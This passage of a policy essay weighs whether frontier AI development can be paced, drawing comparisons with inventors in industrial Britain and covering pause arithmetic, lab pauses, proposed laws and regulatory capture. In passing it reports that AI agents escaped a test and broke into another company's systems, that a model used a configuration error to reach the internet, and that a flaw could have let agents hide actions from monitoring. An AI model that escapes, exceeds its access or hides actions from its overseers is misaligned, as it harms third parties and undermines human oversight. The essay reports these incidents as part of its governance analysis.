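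The record so far is closer to Hanson's prediction. Before April 2024 the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year, so a follower a year behind would have been about 8 points short. Since then it has risen by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag amounts to about 5 points. Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier estimates that open-weight models often followed in less than a year, so the original gap may have been smaller. Still, there is no sign that faster progress has made the gap much wider. The acceleration is modest compared with the one Bostrom has in mind, and the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI research is not yet speeding itself up without outside help.

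Whether a single company can become dominant depends more on its lead over its nearest rival than on its lead over open-weight models. If that lead is one month and capability doubles every four months, the company is about 19% ahead. Capability would have to double about every week to give it even a twentyfold advantage. A group of leading companies four months ahead of everyone else would have the same advantage if capability doubled about every four weeks. The group could therefore get far ahead of the rest of the world well before any one company in it could overpower the others, unless one of them had been hiding a much larger lead.

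## Judging whether development can be steered

Authorities in industrial Britain could pay for inventions they wanted and regulate how employers used machines, but they had no practical way to slow invention itself. The few companies that lead AI development can slow it, and two of them did so briefly in 2026. Whether such restraint can last depends on how closely the companies watch one another and on what a government can withhold from them.

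### Prizes, machine-breakers and factory inspectors

The Society of Arts, founded in 1754, offered rewards for solving problems it had chosen. Meisenzahl and Mokyr give the example of lace-making machines, which the Society hoped would reduce imports from France and provide work for women. Winners had to leave their inventions unpatented, which helped the methods spread. In 1714, Parliament had offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, a problem that the clockmaker John Harrison eventually solved.

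Parliament sometimes paid inventors after they had finished their inventions. Samuel Crompton had finished the spinning mule by 1779 and never patented it, and in 1812 Parliament granted him £5,000. A reward that came 33 years later can't have directed his invention, though it may have encouraged other inventors.

Workers who wanted to stop particular machines got no such help. A Tudor law banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth. Cloth workers asked Parliament to enforce the ban, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites broke stocking frames in Nottinghamshire, shearing frames in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent some 12,000 soldiers to the troubled districts. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering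 a mill owner.

Some Luddites were protesting against how employers used existing machines rather than against new inventions. The stocking frame was more than 200 years old, and the Nottinghamshire knitters objected mainly to employers who used it to make shoddy goods at low rates of pay. Parliament could have regulated such practices without restricting invention, as it later did with child labour. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week, but it still let mill owners install any machine they liked.

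The Act provided four inspectors for about 3,000 mills, or about 750 each. An inspector who visited one mill every working day would have needed about two and a half years to see all of his. But mills were at least easy to find, because they were large buildings that stayed in one place.

### Why nobody could have paused the workshops

A Parliament that wanted to pause invention would first have had to find the inventors. No register of them existed, and even among the successful people on Meisenzahl and Mokyr's list, two fifths never took out a patent. An inspector would also have struggled to tell experiments from ordinary work. The Cleveland ironmasters, for example, experimented with furnaces they needed anyway. Mechanics tried out improvements with the lathes and files they used to earn a living, so rationing those tools would have stopped repairs too. Inventors could also have gone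 abroad, as many artisans did despite the emigration ban.

Watt's patent on the separate condenser came closest to causing a pause. Cornwall had plenty of engineers before 1800, but they all needed that part. A forecaster should therefore count developers and also look for an input that they all need and someone can withhold.

Advanced chips are such an input for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares them with the equipment that governments control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Each item of nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield expects regulators to need to watch only 5–10 companies, because nobody else can pay for the largest training runs. He assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute. He accepts that his case would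 be much weaker if better methods, or training spread across many distant sites, let smaller groups reach the frontier.

### The arithmetic of restraint

Suppose several developers agree not to train a dangerous kind of model, and each independently breaks the agreement with probability p. With n developers, the chance that at least one breaks it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Developers | Chance of a breach if p is 5% | Chance of a breach if p is 1% | Highest p that keeps the chance of a breach to 10% |
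|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 300 | Over 99.99% | 95% | 0.035% |

The probability that a company breaks the agreement has to refer to a definite period. If each company has a 5% chance of breaking it in any one year, the chance that all five companies keep it for five years is only 28% (0.95²⁵).

The same formula explains why prizes suited industrial Britain better than bans. Only one inventor in 300 has to solve the problem for a prize to succeed, but all 300 have to obey a ban for it to work.

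How much the number of developers matters depends on what the agreement is for. If each does an equal share of the research, on average 5% of it continues, whether there are five developers or 300. An agreement that aims only to slow the field could therefore survive many small breaches. The number matters when a single breach could cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent, for instance if one model could escape its developer's control.

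### Rivals that watch one another

The formula assumes that developers decide independently, but AI companies clearly don't. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. In February, Anthropic had made its own restraint depend on its competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

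Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each does best by not cooperating while the others do.

This kind of dependence can destroy an agreement that looked fairly safe. Suppose each company will hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that all its rivals will too, and it thinks each rival has a 5% chance of cheating. With three companies in the agreement, each is just over 90% sure of the other two (0.95²), so it holds back. With five companies, each is only 81% sure of the other four (0.95⁴), so all five break the agreement. If each company instead had an independent 5% chance of cheating, the chance of a breach would be 23%.

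One company's breach can also lead others to breach. If a first breach among five companies gives each of the others a 50% chance of following, any particular company's chance of breaking the agreement rises from 5% to about 14%.

On the other hand, companies can deter cheating by watching one another. A company gains little by breaking an agreement if its rivals find out within days and resume training. If monitoring cuts each company's chance of cheating from 5% to 1%, an agreement among five becomes fairly reliable, as the table shows. The same improvement would hardly help an agreement among 300, and watching 300 developers that closely would be far harder.

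Chinese developers would probably not be part of an American agreement, but their progress depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' compute would shrink the lead more, though the article concludes that they probably wouldn't eliminate it. Nobody has tried either policy, so these estimates are uncertain, but they weaken the common argument that any American slowdown would give China the lead.

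### Pauses by single companies

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In July its agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped parts of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold when Fortune (2026) reported the pause in August. OpenAI says that meeting its stricter security standards has been very costly and has delayed its frontier research.

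The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had slowed down in response would have gone three weeks without being told that training had resumed. Outside inspection was also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

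On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend). The delay did not follow an accident. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also decided not to use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable models during that model's first 14 days, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. Amodei presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

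Six weeks is a long time at the frontier. At a rate of 15 points a year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 1.7 points in six weeks, more than the median step between records. Meanwhile, Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. So a company can delay its own work at some risk to its position, but this alone doesn't make its rivals slow down.

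None of these three pauses depended on there being few developers, since any workshop owner in 1800 could also have stopped work for six weeks. But a pause has more effect when development is concentrated. Stopping one workshop among thousands would have made no difference, while a pause at OpenAI, which had about 28% of the compute of the five large American developers at the end of 2025, can affect a substantial part of frontier research.

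### From promises to law

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate pause. They were concerned that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier. According to Fortune (2026), slowing the whole frontier requires a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

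In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November, he went further and outlined an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

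Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five parts of the proposed law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as some banks have supervisors working on the premises.
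- A company would have to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop the training or use of models above certain levels of capability until safeguards had improved to match. Amodei does not say what those levels should be.

The waiting period would have more effect as AI research sped up. If a company takes 120 days to develop each frontier model, a 60-day wait keeps the newest model out of half the work on the next one. If AI cut that to 30 days, the same wait would keep the newest model out of all the work on its successor, and older models or people would have to do it. Anthropic's own 14-day wait covers only 12% of a 120-day cycle, so it is a much weaker restraint at that pace.

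OpenAI responded within hours. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said the limit would rise as safeguards improved. The Chinese edition of UA.News' article points out that they didn't specify a role for government or a penalty for breaking the limit. They suggested tracking a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this accuracy differently. Companies would struggle to enforce a shared limit if they could not compare their scores.

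Other critics thought Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go beyond a federal law, but considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips that a slowdown would make less necessary, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down at all.

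Companies that agreed to slow down could also break competition law. An agreement is easier to reach when there are few developers, but it also looks more like a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the same worry inside the laboratories. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. A law requiring a pause would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

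President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, not a law, and those three measures would not limit the speed of development.

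Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, after three years a developer needs only 1/27 as much compute for the same capability, and could stay below the threshold.

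Illinois requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This threshold spares small firms, but it could also miss a start-up with billions in investment and no product yet. State lawmakers have also begun to act together. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws call the recent hacking by AI agents a warning shot.

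The table considers whether each measure would still work if there were hundreds of frontier developers.

| Measure | Does it depend on there being few developers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing the whole frontier | Largely | Someone has to monitor every large training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Largely | Ten evaluators per company means 50 people for five companies and 3,000 for 300 |
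| Waiting period before a model helps build its successor | Largely | Inspectors have to check how each company uses its models internally |
| White House accord | Yes | It has no penalties, so it relies on every important developer choosing to comply |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In practice, not in law | The rules cover any number of developers, but the Commission has limited staff to enforce them |
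| Illinois audits | Only slightly | Each developer can hire its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts |

### What it costs to rely on a few companies

A government that relies on a few companies for restraint also relies on them for expertise, which the companies can use to influence the rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in the same week of June that Altman met congressional leaders. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to protect established firms. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Anthropic Armageddon*, makes the same charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to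 slow.

Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training. Such exemptions help the smallest firms but can hinder those about to become serious rivals. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion but 10% for one that has just reached $500 million. Since Amodei has not said what the threshold should be, nobody can yet tell which companies his proposed law would help.

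Public attention may limit this influence. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public and business loses power as an issue becomes more politically important. His argument is reasonable for the present, but public interest may fade before regulators have settled the details. Business influence also does not require concentration, since Parliament favoured machine owners when Britain had thousands of them.

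Concentration also gives companies power over people who never agreed to it. Marciniak calls this private governance and sees the greatest danger where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. Fortune (2026) gives an example from 1883, when railway companies divided the United States and Canada into four time zones, a useful change that private companies decided. Amodei has expressed unease about how quickly power has concentrated in AI, and says that chance partly determined who ended up leading.

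Concentration also gives governments power, which they may use badly. In 2026, American export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks. An official in 1800 could not have taken the leading version of a technology out of use so quickly. But Fortune reports that the administration made its decisions about frontier models in those months with few rules and little transparency. Freedom Bunker reports a related objection to Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

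A third drawback is that a few developers may try fewer approaches, which was Frey's worry about central direction. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that relying on a handful of very large models limits innovation. They propose a system in which "judge" models rate what thousands of smaller, specialised models do well, and a "router" sends each request to the most suitable one. Most of these researchers work for Martian, a company that develops routers, so they have a stake in the idea. A router can also choose only among models that somebody has already trained. But if such systems did match the largest models, regulators who watched only the largest training runs would miss them, and development would become harder to steer.

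Finally, the leading companies can delay the next dangerous capability, but no agreement among developers can recall a model whose parameters are already public. Open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026, so a pause starting then would leave everyone with roughly the capability that the leaders had released that many months earlier. People could also keep fine-tuning those models and connecting them to better tools.

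### One joint project

Some people would go further and replace the competing companies with a single project. Belfield proposes a partnership between companies and a group of allied governments, led by the United States, that would carry out the largest training runs at secure sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that succeeded, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Governments would control access to advanced chips to encourage companies and countries to join.

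Belfield favours a project shared by several governments, partly because of cost. He thinks that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, could be possible by 2030. It would need about five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise. Another reason is security. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, so none could be confident of stopping criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing a model. He also expects a shared project to be more legitimate than one run by a large company or a single state, and less likely to provoke a race.

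On the arithmetic above, merging five companies into one project reduces the chance of a breach from 23% to 5%. The merger would make a breach more likely only if the merged project were more than four times as likely as a single company to break the rules. That is possible, because the project would have no rival to expose its mistakes, and the governments that were supposed to restrain it would also be its partners. It would meet all four of Marciniak's conditions for dangerous private power, except that the power would be partly public. One theft could also take everything that the five companies now keep separately.

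A merger would also remove some useful competition. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and Mowshowitz replies that the same rivalry also speeds up the race for capability. But a single project would have nobody to copy, and if its managers rejected a promising safety method, there would be no other frontier developer to try it.

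The project also would not end competition between countries. If China responded with its own project, there would be two developers, and if each had a 5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10%. Each side would still have to decide whether to trust the other, but it would have only one rival to watch. This would improve on having five companies and several Chinese ones only if each government let the other check what it was training.
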